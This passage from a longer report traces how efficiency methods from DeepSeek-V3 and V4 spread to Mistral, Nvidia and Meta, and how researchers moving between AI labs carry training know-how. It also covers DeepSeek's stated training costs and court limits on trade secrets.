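DeepSeek-V3 does most of its multiplications on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one very large number can force the program to round all the others crudely. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company rescaled numbers in small groups so that an outlier affects only its own group. It used groups of 128 for the data passing through the model and blocks of 128 × 128 for the parameters. It also found that Nvidia's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits when adding up the products, which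 caused errors of nearly 2 per cent in one test. DeepSeek's program therefore moves the partial sum to a 32-bit format after every 128 products.

DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. Their loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 16-bit training. By the compute exponent OpenAI measured in 2020, a loss 0.25 per cent higher is equivalent to training with about 5 per cent less compute, which is far smaller than the possible gain in speed.

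DeepSeek also changed how V3 spreads work among its experts. A router tends to favour a few of them, which leaves others undertrained and their chips idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. V3 gives each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router selects. After each training step, the program lowers the bonus by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by the same amount for underused ones.

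In a test with a 229-billion-parameter model, using the bonus instead of a penalty raised the score on primary-school maths problems from 70.7 to 74.5 per cent, though the MMLU score fell from 68.3 to 67.2. In a further experiment, a penalty that required balance within every passage gave a loss of 2.258, while the bonus and a penalty that required balance only across a whole batch both gave 2.253. The gain therefore seems to come from letting a passage on one subject use some experts more than others, and a developer could also get it with a batch-wide penalty. V3 itself still has a very small penalty for extreme cases of imbalance.

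The experts are on different chips, and sending tokens between them would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that runs communication and computation at the same time, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. It also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, because the links between machines are about three times slower than those inside them.

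### What the $5.6 million covers

The V3 report multiplies the hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

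The reported 2.664 million GPU hours are plausible. The main run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which works out to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or roughly a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A competent team can achieve that, so the figure gives no reason to suspect undisclosed chips.

DeepSeek states that the total leaves out earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries and data costs. The report describes test runs for 8-bit training, load balancing and predicting two tokens at once, which make it possible to estimate some of the missing compute. By the rule of six operations per active parameter and token, these runs used about 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, assuming no two tests shared a run. That is a fifth of the main run's compute, or about $1 million at the same cost per operation. The estimate covers only the experiments that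 DeepSeek reported.

The $5.6 million is therefore the cost of repeating the final run with every setting already known. Comparing that figure with what a rival spent on developing a model is misleading, and it is safer to compare compute. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model, more than 11 times as much as DeepSeek used for V3, but V3's base model scored higher on most tasks in DeepSeek's own tests. Llama was slightly better at plain text prediction (0.542 bits per byte against 0.548). V3's lead on the tasks may come partly from its training text, in which DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code.

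### Code and advice to chip makers

In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek released several of its own programs: FlashMLA for compressed attention, DeepGEMM for 8-bit multiplication, DeepEP for sending tokens between experts, the DualPipe schedule, and a file system for feeding data to the chips. A team that reads about 8-bit training still has to write the programs that make it fast, and the release saved other developers some of that work. It did not include the complete training framework, and the main programs were written for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H800.

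Outsiders could also improve the methods DeepSeek published. DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's parameters, and Wang and Kantarcioglu report that other researchers soon found a way to remove the second copy.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* appeared in May 2025 and linked the model's design to the weaknesses of its hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market under American export rules. The H800 had slower connections between chips than the standard version, so DeepSeek put a lot of effort into making chips communicate efficiently. In the V3 report, DeepSeek had already asked manufacturers for more precise 8-bit addition, support for rescaling in small groups, and separate hardware for moving data.

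### Sparse attention and V4

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. Reasoning models need a lot of computation for this because they write very long texts. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2 first as an experiment in September 2025 and then in full that December (DeepSeek, 2026). The model has a small component that scores the earlier tokens using little computation, and the main attention mechanism then processes only those with the highest scores.

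DeepSeek-V4, released as a preview in April 2026, combines this selection with compression. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains that some layers merge the stored entries of every four tokens into one and then select among the merged entries. Other layers compress much more heavily and read everything that is left. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report, estimates the effect for a text of a million tokens:

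| Model | Active parameters | Compute per token, compared with V3.2 | KV cache, compared with V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 27% | 10% |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 10% | 7% |

The savings in training are smaller. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three-quarters as much as V3. In the company's internal tests, the V4-Flash base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks. V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. DeepSeek followed Meta's approach of training on far more text to make the model cheaper to use.

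V4 also passes information between layers along several parallel channels instead of one. An earlier version often made training unstable, because the signal could grow as it passed through many layers. DeepSeek required the matrix that mixes the channels to have non-negative entries, with every row and column adding up to one, which prevents the mixing step from amplifying the signal.

DeepSeek shrank the KV cache further with V4.1-Flash in September 2026. A summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026) puts it at 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's and 1/437 of that of DeepSeek's 2023 model. That ratio implies a cache of about 389,000 bytes per token in 2023. The figure fell to 70,000 with V3 and, less than two years later, to 890. Some of the reduction comes from storing numbers less precisely. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report, describes a 4-bit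 cache that several layers share. Franzen (2026), writing for VentureBeat, gives the off-peak price of cached input as $0.003 per million tokens, a fiftieth of the price of new input.

### Where the methods came from

DeepSeek's papers cite their sources, so readers can trace most of these methods to earlier work.

| DeepSeek's method | Earlier published work | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling study | Scaling laws (2020) and Chinchilla (2022) | OpenAI, DeepMind |
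| Mixture of experts | Sparse expert layers (2017), GShard and Switch Transformer | Google |
| An expert that every token uses | A prototype of 2022 | Microsoft |
| Smaller KV cache | Heads that share keys and values (2019 and 2023) | Google |
| 8-bit training | An 8-bit format (2022) and its use in training language models (2023) | Nvidia with partners, Microsoft |
| Predicting two tokens at once | Multi-token prediction (2024) | Meta |

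This is better evidence of influence than an ordinary citation, because DeepSeek describes its designs as changes to these particular methods and in several cases tests them against the originals. A follower can also add a good deal to what it borrows. MLA works differently from Google's shared heads, and DeepSeek claims to have been the first to show that 8-bit training works for an extremely large model. Not all the sources were Western. V4's parallel channels build on work at the Chinese company ByteDance, and its optimiser, Muon, came from an American researcher before Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, adapted it for large models.

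DeepSeek used Google's published research on mixtures of experts years after it appeared, when DeepSeek had a particular reason to save compute and communication. Every developer had the same opportunity to use Google's papers, so the papers alone can't explain why DeepSeek benefited from them more than most.

### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek has described its data in much less detail than its engineering. The V3 report mentions 14.8 trillion "high-quality and diverse tokens", with more mathematics, code and languages than V2's, but does not name the collections. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* found the V4 report similarly vague, with no datasets or licences named. A rival could therefore copy V3's design closely and still get a worse model. DeepSeek's own scaling study implies that, without knowing the data, the rival might not know the right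 model size either.

DeepSeek also discloses little about what went wrong in training. It reports that it never had to roll V3 back to an earlier version during training. V4 seems to have been harder to train. In an article from the Beijing news outlet 36Kr, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, unnamed insiders describe a relatively serious training failure in mid-2025, while DeepSeek was moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. The V4 report has a section on preventing unstable training, but a competitor would learn more from a full account of the failed run, including what it cost.

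Some of DeepSeek's claims about its results are also hard to check. When it announced that V4.1-Flash would replace the much larger V4-Pro, it said the new model had done better in tests of performance, cost and speed. According to PyTorchKR, that claim appears only in the announcement and customer documentation, and DeepSeek did not publish the data behind it.

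## What Western developers took from Chinese labs, 2025–2026

DeepSeek had built V3 on methods from Google, Microsoft, Meta and others, and within about a year Western developers were building on V3. The best evidence is a technical report that names a Chinese method, or released model files that reproduce one. Executives' statements are weaker evidence, because a company may not do what its chief executive expects or intends. Press reports based on anonymous employees are weaker still.

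DeepSeek's papers were not influential straight away. DeepSeek published its mixture-of-experts paper in January 2024 and released V3 in December 2024. But according to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, V3 gained wide attention and adoption only after R1 appeared in January 2025. As with GPT-3, a striking product seems to have led people to go back and read the earlier papers.

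### Mistral adapts V3's design

The French company Mistral released its open-weight model Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) lists 675 billion parameters, of which the model uses 41 billion for each token. About 2.5 billion of the model's parameters process images. Without those, it has 673 billion parameters and uses 39 billion for each token, compared with 671 billion and 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3.

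Mistral's Large 3 is a close adaptation of DeepSeek-V3. Raschka examined the released model and found "exactly the same architecture" as V3's, including the compressed attention memory, except that Mistral had halved the number of experts and doubled their size. Nvidia, which worked with Mistral to speed up the model on its chips, counts 128 experts per layer, about half as many as in R1. Red Hat's guide to running the models, *About Mistral 3 large language models*, calls the design DeepSeek-V3-style but lists two more differences. Mistral uses a different formula to turn the router's scores into a choice of experts, and it handles long texts with a method from Meta's Llama 4.

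The software used to run Mistral Large 3 provides independent evidence that its design resembles DeepSeek's. Large 3 has a small companion model that guesses several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them all at once. In vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, the code for this companion, *mistral_large_3_eagle*, adapts the program's DeepSeek-V2 model and uses the same layers. Programmers can reuse code this way only if the two designs perform almost the same operations.

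Mistral uses its own tokenizer, so Raschka thinks it trained the model from scratch instead of starting from V3's parameters. Mistral published no technical report. The released files show how the layers are arranged, but not the training text, the optimiser or the numerical precision used in training. Outsiders can't tell whether Mistral also followed DeepSeek's training methods, or how much it learned from DeepSeek's papers and how much from DeepSeek's published code and parameters.

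Copying the design did not put Mistral ahead. Raschka judged Large 3 about as good as DeepSeek-V3.1, but DeepSeek had released V3.2 a day before Mistral's announcement. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had already adapted V3's design in July 2025 for Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter open-weight model.

Mistral seems to have kept parts of the design. Its Small 4 model of March 2026 has 128 experts and sends each token to four of them, as Large 3 does, plus one that every token uses, according to vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*. There is less evidence about Mistral's next flagship. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes a "granular" mixture of experts with 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active. "Granular" usually means many small experts, which DeepSeek had recommended, but the description does not give their number or say where the design came from. Anyone can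 now download the parameters, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, so outsiders can make the same comparison they made for Large 3.

### Nvidia names its sources

Nvidia released an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters in March 2026. Its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), credits DeepSeek with two of the methods it used, including the adjustable bonus that spreads tokens evenly among the experts. Nvidia changed the bonus by 0.001 at each update, as DeepSeek did for V3, and added a small penalty of the older kind from Google.

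DeepSeek first described the bonus in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), where it tested the method on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on at most 300 billion tokens. It then showed with V3 that the method also worked at full scale. Nvidia relied on the method in a large run of its own, training its model on 25 trillion tokens with about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than half the compute of V3's main run.

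The other method is to train a model to predict several tokens ahead. Meta's researchers published it in 2024, DeepSeek used it in V3, and Nvidia cites both. American developers thus got evidence from a Chinese model that an American idea worked at large scale. Nvidia improved the method by training the extra predictors to share their parameters, so that the finished model can use the same predictor repeatedly to guess further ahead. When the predictor guessed seven tokens at a time, Nvidia's model accepted an average of 3.45 tokens per check, compared with 2.70 for R1.

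Nvidia did not adopt DeepSeek's compressed attention memory. Most of its model's layers don't use attention at all, and the few attention layers rely on Google's shared keys and values. With two shared heads of 128 numbers each, such a layer stores

2 × 2 × 128 = 512 numbers per token,

compared with 576 in each layer of V3. But V3 stores that much in all 61 of its layers, while Nvidia's model does so only in its few attention layers, so its cache grows much more slowly as the text gets longer. In place of most attention layers Nvidia used a different design, Mamba-2, whose memory stays the same size however long the text is.

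Another part of the model resembles DeepSeek's work, but there is no clear evidence that Nvidia borrowed it. Nvidia compresses each token from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before sending it to the experts, then uses the savings to run four times as many experts. Its name for this design, LatentMoE, resembles DeepSeek's "multi-head latent attention", and Nvidia, like DeepSeek, argues that more combinations of experts improve a model. However, in its report Nvidia attributes the design to its own analysis of where existing models waste time and memory.

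### Models that only resemble DeepSeek's

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was the first Llama model to use a mixture of experts, but its design alone does not show that Meta drew on DeepSeek's work. Google had developed the technique years earlier, and Llama 4 came out less than three months after R1, which left little time to redesign and train such large models. Its design also differs from that of DeepSeek's V3. The Scout version has only 16 experts. Like V3, the larger Maverick has one expert that every token uses, but it sends each token to only one of its 128 others. Meta may still have taken something from DeepSeek's earlier papers.

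OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, have even less in common with V3. According to Raschka, the smaller one has 32 fairly large experts and uses four for each token. Neither model has an expert that every token uses, and both use Google's shared heads rather than DeepSeek's compressed memory. Raschka thinks OpenAI probably designed them for the open-source community, so they are weak evidence of how the models behind ChatGPT are built.

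Two other American open-weight models look somewhat like Chinese ones. Raschka says Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, resembles Alibaba's Qwen3, but he thinks the resemblance comes from Olmo's own predecessor. He considers GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, perhaps the closest match to Arcee AI's Trinity Large, and their base models perform almost equally well. Similar performance doesn't show that one company used the other's methods, and most of the components these models share are older than the models themselves. The evidence of borrowing is stronger for Mistral, which combined the same unusual parts in the same way as V3.

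### Meta tests a loss function from MiniMax

Meta's researchers did use Chinese work openly in a study of reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, wanted to predict the result of a long training run from its early stages, as Kaplan's scaling laws had made possible for ordinary training. The study came mainly from Meta, with researchers from several universities, and used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They fitted the share of mathematical problems a model solves to the formula

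score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ),

where R₀ is the score before this training and C is the compute. A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The curve flattens at the top because no model can solve more than all the problems.

With this formula, the team could tell whether a method raises the ceiling or only reaches it sooner. A method that looks better in a short run may have a lower ceiling and do worse in a long one. The team compared published recipes from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Mistral, as well as DAPO, a method from ByteDance and its university partners. It then combined methods that other developers had published into its own recipe, ScaleRL.

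They chose CISPO for the loss function, which the Shanghai company MiniMax had introduced four months earlier in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Reinforcement learning usually updates a model several times on the same batch of answers, so the model's token probabilities drift from what they were when it wrote the answers. DeepSeek's algorithm and DAPO limit the effect of this drift by setting a limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If the limit is 1.2 and the ratio for a token in a successful answer reaches 1.5, that token stops contributing to the update. CISPO instead reduces the token's weight to 1.2, so the model still learns from it. MiniMax had found that dropping such tokens was the main reason its models learned poorly. In its own test, CISPO matched DAPO's results with half as many training steps.

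Khatri and colleagues also adopted a numerical fix from MiniMax. Developers generally use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train the model, and the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. These differences distort the ratio used in the loss. MiniMax found that they were largest in the model's last layer, so it calculated that layer in 32-bit precision in both programs. When Meta's team did the same in its basic set-up, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the margin of error of about 0.02.

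Both changes mattered less once the team combined all its chosen methods. Switching the complete recipe back to DAPO's loss left the ceiling about the same and lowered the slope B from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stays the same, that reduces the share of the possible gain achieved at twice the midpoint compute from 80 to 77 per cent. The 32-bit correction made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter test model within the full recipe, though it still helped Llama 4 Scout. The team kept both changes, partly because they made training more stable and less sensitive to settings.

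Other Chinese teams also contributed to ScaleRL. It started from a variant of DeepSeek's GRPO, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* also notes. ByteDance had filtered out questions on which every answer earns the same reward, and Zhipu and Alibaba had cut off overlong reasoning. Western researchers contributed too. Mistral had already used the arrangement that keeps the chips busy while the model writes answers, and CISPO itself builds on a technique that the American statistician Edward Ionides published in 2008.

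The study is strong evidence that Meta's researchers read, tested and used Chinese methods. It does not show that Meta used ScaleRL to train any of its products. The table lists the cases where a document links a Chinese method to a Western model or study.

| Method | Chinese source | Western user | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's overall design, with compressed attention memory | DeepSeek | Mistral Large 3 | Released model, examined by Raschka; code in vLLM |
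| Adjustable bonus for underused experts | DeepSeek | Nvidia | Named in *Nemotron 3 Super* |
| Predicting several tokens ahead | DeepSeek, after Meta | Nvidia | Named in *Nemotron 3 Super* |
| Rewards compared within a group of answers | DeepSeek | Meta's ScaleRL study | Named by Khatri and colleagues |
| CISPO loss function | MiniMax | Meta's ScaleRL study | Named and tested by Khatri and colleagues |
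| 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer | MiniMax | Meta's ScaleRL study | Named and tested by Khatri and colleagues |

### What executives expected

No comparable document exists for the American companies that keep their best models closed. The most detailed statement from one of their leaders is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei accepted that DeepSeek had in some respects come close to the best American models at lower cost, but denied that this was surprising.

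DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* reports how Dario Amodei explained V3's low training cost. He said the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be enough worse than the American models of a year earlier to halve the expected cost again. He reasoned that V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those models, even if DeepSeek had done nothing unusual.

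The figures roughly fit the argument. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, and Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. But the factor of two is his own estimate, and he competes with DeepSeek. He was also defending American restrictions on selling chips to China, which would have looked less useful if DeepSeek had found a way to use far fewer chips.

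Even if V3's cost was on trend, the methods that lowered it could still have been new to Anthropic. Costs fall because developers keep finding new methods, and people can predict the fall without foreseeing the methods. Amodei allowed for this when he predicted that laboratories would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency methods "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them", as quoted in the notes *Dario Amodei — On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He did not say which methods Anthropic already had. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, he again attributed the cheap training to a continuing fall in costs and said that people who had not followed the field had misread it.

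Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in late January 2025 that DeepSeek had made advances that Meta hoped to use in its own systems. At the time, investors were asking whether Meta was spending too much on AI. In the ScaleRL study, published nearly nine months later, Meta's researchers used methods from Chinese labs, though the most useful ones came from MiniMax rather than DeepSeek.

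*Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) relays a report by the news site The Information that Meta had set up four groups to study DeepSeek. Two were to work out how DeepSeek had lowered the cost of training and running its models, one was to find out what data it had used, and one was to consider changes to Llama's design. This is the best-known account of Meta's reaction but also the least reliable, because the description of the groups' tasks came from a single anonymous employee. Meta told The Information only that it regularly evaluated all competing models.

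The story is plausible. DeepSeek had said little about its training data, which would explain why Meta assigned one group to investigate it. But assigning engineers to study a rival does not show that they learned anything useful, and the article appeared too early to report what they found.

### Whether the leaders gained

DeepSeek's openness may have helped companies with far more compute than it had. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would spend up to $65 billion on AI that year, and at that scale the same percentage saving frees much more compute than it would at DeepSeek's. The largest run in the ScaleRL study took 100,000 hours of chip time, the same number DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero on older and slower chips. Meta could thus spend more compute on checking a training recipe than DeepSeek had spent on its experimental reasoning model. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gained in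 the same way, knowledge was now flowing from a follower to the leaders.

However, none of the developers documented as using Chinese labs' methods was clearly a leader. Mistral, Nvidia and Meta all had weaker language models in 2025 than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The documents therefore show methods spreading among followers, much as Nvidia's published training software had helped AI21, Naver and Meta in 2021.

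The competing interpretation is that the closed laboratories already had methods as good as DeepSeek's, so only open-weight developers gained. Amodei's cost trend supports this. OpenAI also had a working reasoning model four months before R1, so it must have solved the same problems in some form. Some of DeepSeek's engineering compensated for slow connections between its export-restricted chips, a problem American companies did not have.

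This interpretation relies heavily on the companies' own word. A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* on the forum LessWrong asked whether R1-Zero's approach was already obvious to the large laboratories or Amodei was deliberately playing it down. o1's existence does not settle this, because OpenAI might have trained it using simple rules to reward correct answers, as DeepSeek did, or using a more expensive method that R1-Zero showed to be unnecessary.

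The published evidence is bound to favour the view that only open-weight developers gained, because they publish reports and parameters. If OpenAI or Anthropic had adopted compressed attention memory in 2025, outsiders could not have confirmed it. Customers can measure a closed model's speed, its price, how much text it accepts and how well it answers, but they can't see the number of experts, the numerical format or the loss function. A lower price might reflect any of these, newer chips or a decision to accept less profit. Even basic figures are rare. Amodei's remark about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was new to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, although the model had been on sale for seven months.

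xAI provided a rare direct look at a closed model in August 2025, when it released the parameters of Grok 2.5, its main commercial model of the previous year. Raschka found eight large experts, an older arrangement than DeepSeek's many small ones, together with an extra block that every token uses. xAI had plenty of money and chips, and DeepSeek had published its case for small experts in January 2024. At least one closed American developer was therefore selling a model without an equivalent of a method that DeepSeek had already described. xAI was a young company, so this says little about what Google or OpenAI had, but it does count against the claim that all the closed laboratories were ahead of DeepSeek's papers.

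## Researchers who change employer, leaks and copied outputs

Competitors can still learn from a laboratory after it stops publishing. They can hire researchers who know its methods, read any details of its models that leak to journalists, or buy access to a model and record its answers. Rivals have learned from each other in all three ways, but the information they gained differed from one to the next.

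### What experience adds to a published method

Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute to develop GPT-3 (90 per cent interval $15 million to $130 million), of which $12 million went on the final training run. For OPT-175B, Meta's replica, the estimates are $6 million and $1.7 million. In both cases, more than two-thirds of the money went on preliminary experiments and trial and error. A paper usually lists the settings that worked, but the people who ran the experiments also remember what failed and how they found the cause.

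The same study puts salaries for an average project of this kind at $1.7 million and total compute at 16 times as much, about $27 million. If experienced researchers saved a tenth of the compute, the saving would exceed the whole team's salaries. That calculation excludes the cost of attracting such researchers, which has since risen greatly.

*Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness* (Tay, 2024) describes what a Google researcher could take to a start-up. A large company might test its designs at 1, 8, 64 and 300 billion parameters and keep the best ones at each step. Tay's company, Reka, couldn't afford this. Its researchers changed many settings at once, relied on intuition from earlier jobs, and needed only a few short trial runs before training models with 7 and 21 billion parameters. Tay says that Reka's models matched Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in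 less than a year. However, he was promoting his own company, and founders who relied on intuition and failed have less reason to write about it.

Much of what Tay had relied on stayed behind at Google. A training run for a 20-billion-parameter model there had once continued by accident for a month without failing, whereas some of the GPU clusters Reka rented broke down every few hours. Google's software was no longer practical either, so Tay had to get used to tools that most programmers outside Google take for granted.

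Researchers who have seen a large training run succeed can also persuade a new employer to pay for one, though Cottier could not tell how much such inside knowledge influenced GPT-3's rivals.

### Where the authors of the scaling papers went

Many researchers who wrote the main scaling papers later worked for competitors. The author lists and credits of later papers confirm most of the moves below.

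| Scaling paper | Researchers | Later employer |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2017 | Sharan Narang | Google, then Meta |
| Baidu, 2017 | Yanqi Zhou | Google |
| Baidu, 2017 | Mostofa Patwary | Nvidia |
| Baidu, 2017 | Heewoo Jun | OpenAI |
| Baidu, 2017 | Joel Hestness | Cerebras |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei | Anthropic |
| DeepMind, 2022 | Arthur Mensch, Diego de Las Casas | Mistral |
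| DeepMind, 2022 | Jordan Hoffmann, Karen Simonyan | Inflection, then Microsoft |
| DeepMind, 2022 | Trevor Cai, Jack Rae | OpenAI |
| DeepMind, 2022 | Oriol Vinyals | Discovery Loop, a start-up |

The Baidu researchers still believed in scale after they changed employers, but this did not ensure that their new employers divided compute well between model size and training data. Narang is second author on Google's PaLM paper, and Patwary is second author on the Megatron-Turing NLG paper. Both models had far too many parameters for their training data. Baidu's curves implied that data should grow faster than model size, but they came from recurrent networks and did not address how to divide a fixed compute budget, so the two men had reason not to apply them directly. Hestness's team at Cerebras later took its ratio of training data to parameters from DeepMind's paper.

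Mistral brought together people from several of the projects that had tested or applied scaling laws. Its first model paper lists Mensch and de Las Casas alongside four people from Meta's LLaMA team and Teven Le Scao, who was lead author on BigScience's study of how to use a million GPU hours. Mistral released the 7-billion-parameter model in September 2023, about five months after the company was founded. It reported that the model beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every test it ran, but did not disclose the number of training tokens. Mistral's researchers therefore knew far more about how to train such a model than outsiders could learn from the paper.

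OpenAI's GPT-4 credits list both Cai and Rae. So OpenAI could have learned about the Chinchilla result from colleagues, from the paper, or, if the disputed notes of Altman's remarks are right, from its own experiments.

### Anthropic's first models

Five of the ten people who wrote OpenAI's scaling paper had moved to Anthropic by the end of 2021. Anthropic's founders had nothing to learn from that paper or the GPT-3 paper, which several of them had helped to write. They had an advantage over other readers because they also knew what OpenAI had left out, such as how its training software worked and which experiments had failed.

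In December 2021, within a year of its founding, Anthropic described language models with up to 52 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. Training the largest took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or two-fifths of GPT-3's compute. EleutherAI, which could read the published research but had few chips, used less than half as much compute as Anthropic had for the model it released two months later.

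Experience probably helped Anthropic work quickly, but money probably did too. It raised $124 million in May 2021, about two and a half times Cottier's estimate of GPT-3's full compute cost. By that August, AI21 had already trained a model of GPT-3's size using OpenAI's published settings and Nvidia's software, so a well-funded company could train a model that large without hiring the people who had built GPT-3.

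Anthropic's largest model had 7.7 tokens per parameter, more than any of the large models that OpenAI's competitors had announced by then. Its founders may already have suspected that Kaplan's rule favoured model size too much. But Anthropic trained its smaller models on the same 400 billion tokens, just as OpenAI had used one fixed number for its own models, and a research company has other reasons to prefer a model that is cheap to run. The early models therefore show that an experienced team could start quickly, but they are weak evidence that it brought a better scaling rule.

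### Who has been leaving DeepMind

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to study moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. The 10 per cent of companies that gained the most AI workers received 56 per cent of all AI workers' moves in 2010 and 73 per cent in 2022. But in the United States, about 73 per cent of the companies most central to these moves kept that position from one year to the next, compared with about 91 per cent for other kinds of work.

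Li and colleagues identified AI jobs by keywords, and the ten US companies they found most central include Walmart and General Motors. The results therefore describe hiring across the economy more than competition among a few laboratories.

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports more recent data on the laboratories, from an analysis of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies by Zeki Data, a British company. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one who left, down from twelve in the second quarter of 2023. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2 per cent of those who left and 15.6 per cent of those who joined.

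Zeki compiled these figures from public information, which may miss people, and gave them exclusively to Fortune. The figures exclude managers, some of whom know the most about a laboratory's plans. The article gives percentages of leavers but not their number, and DeepMind did not respond to a request for comment. Even an exact count would not show how much any of these people knew about training large models.

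Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the losses coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules. If the rules did drive researchers away, DeepMind kept methods unpublished but pushed people who knew them towards its competitors. The timing is the main evidence for this, and there are other explanations for the departures. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a CNBC report that many researchers were frustrated by limited access to Google's chips, which Google also sells to Anthropic. Current and former staff also mentioned low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public.

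Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Google's work on Gemini, left for OpenAI in June 2026. He had left Google once before and returned in 2024, when Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license technology from his start-up, Character.ai (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*).

Shazeer's best-known ideas reached rivals through freely available papers long before OpenAI hired him. He co-wrote the transformer paper and was lead author of the papers on sparse expert layers and shared attention memory that DeepSeek later built on. By hiring him, OpenAI gained his future work and whatever he had learned from training Gemini that he could use without revealing Google's secrets.

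### Chinese researchers returning from the United States

Some senior researchers have moved from American companies to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui spent about 17 years at Google before joining ByteDance in 2025 to lead research on its models. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked with researchers at Google and Facebook. Li and colleagues count only moves between companies in the same region, so their data can't show how common moves like Wu's are.

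DeepSeek relied much less on returning researchers. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. Nearly a quarter had some experience at American institutions, and most of those had gone back to China. Such experience can mean a year at a university, so the share who had seen a leading American laboratory's methods must be smaller. Returning staff can't have brought most of what DeepSeek knew, though one well-informed person can tell many colleagues about a method.

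### What contracts and courts can stop

California generally does not enforce non-compete clauses, which forbid an employee to join a rival for a set period, so a researcher can leave one San Francisco laboratory and start at another the following week. British courts will enforce reasonable clauses, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind barred some staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year while continuing to pay them. A year is much longer than the roughly four months DeepSeek and Moonshot needed to match o1's results.

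Trade-secret law applies even where non-compete clauses do not, but companies have found it hard to use against rivals who hire their staff. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code, to their new jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 without allowing xAI to file it again, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*.

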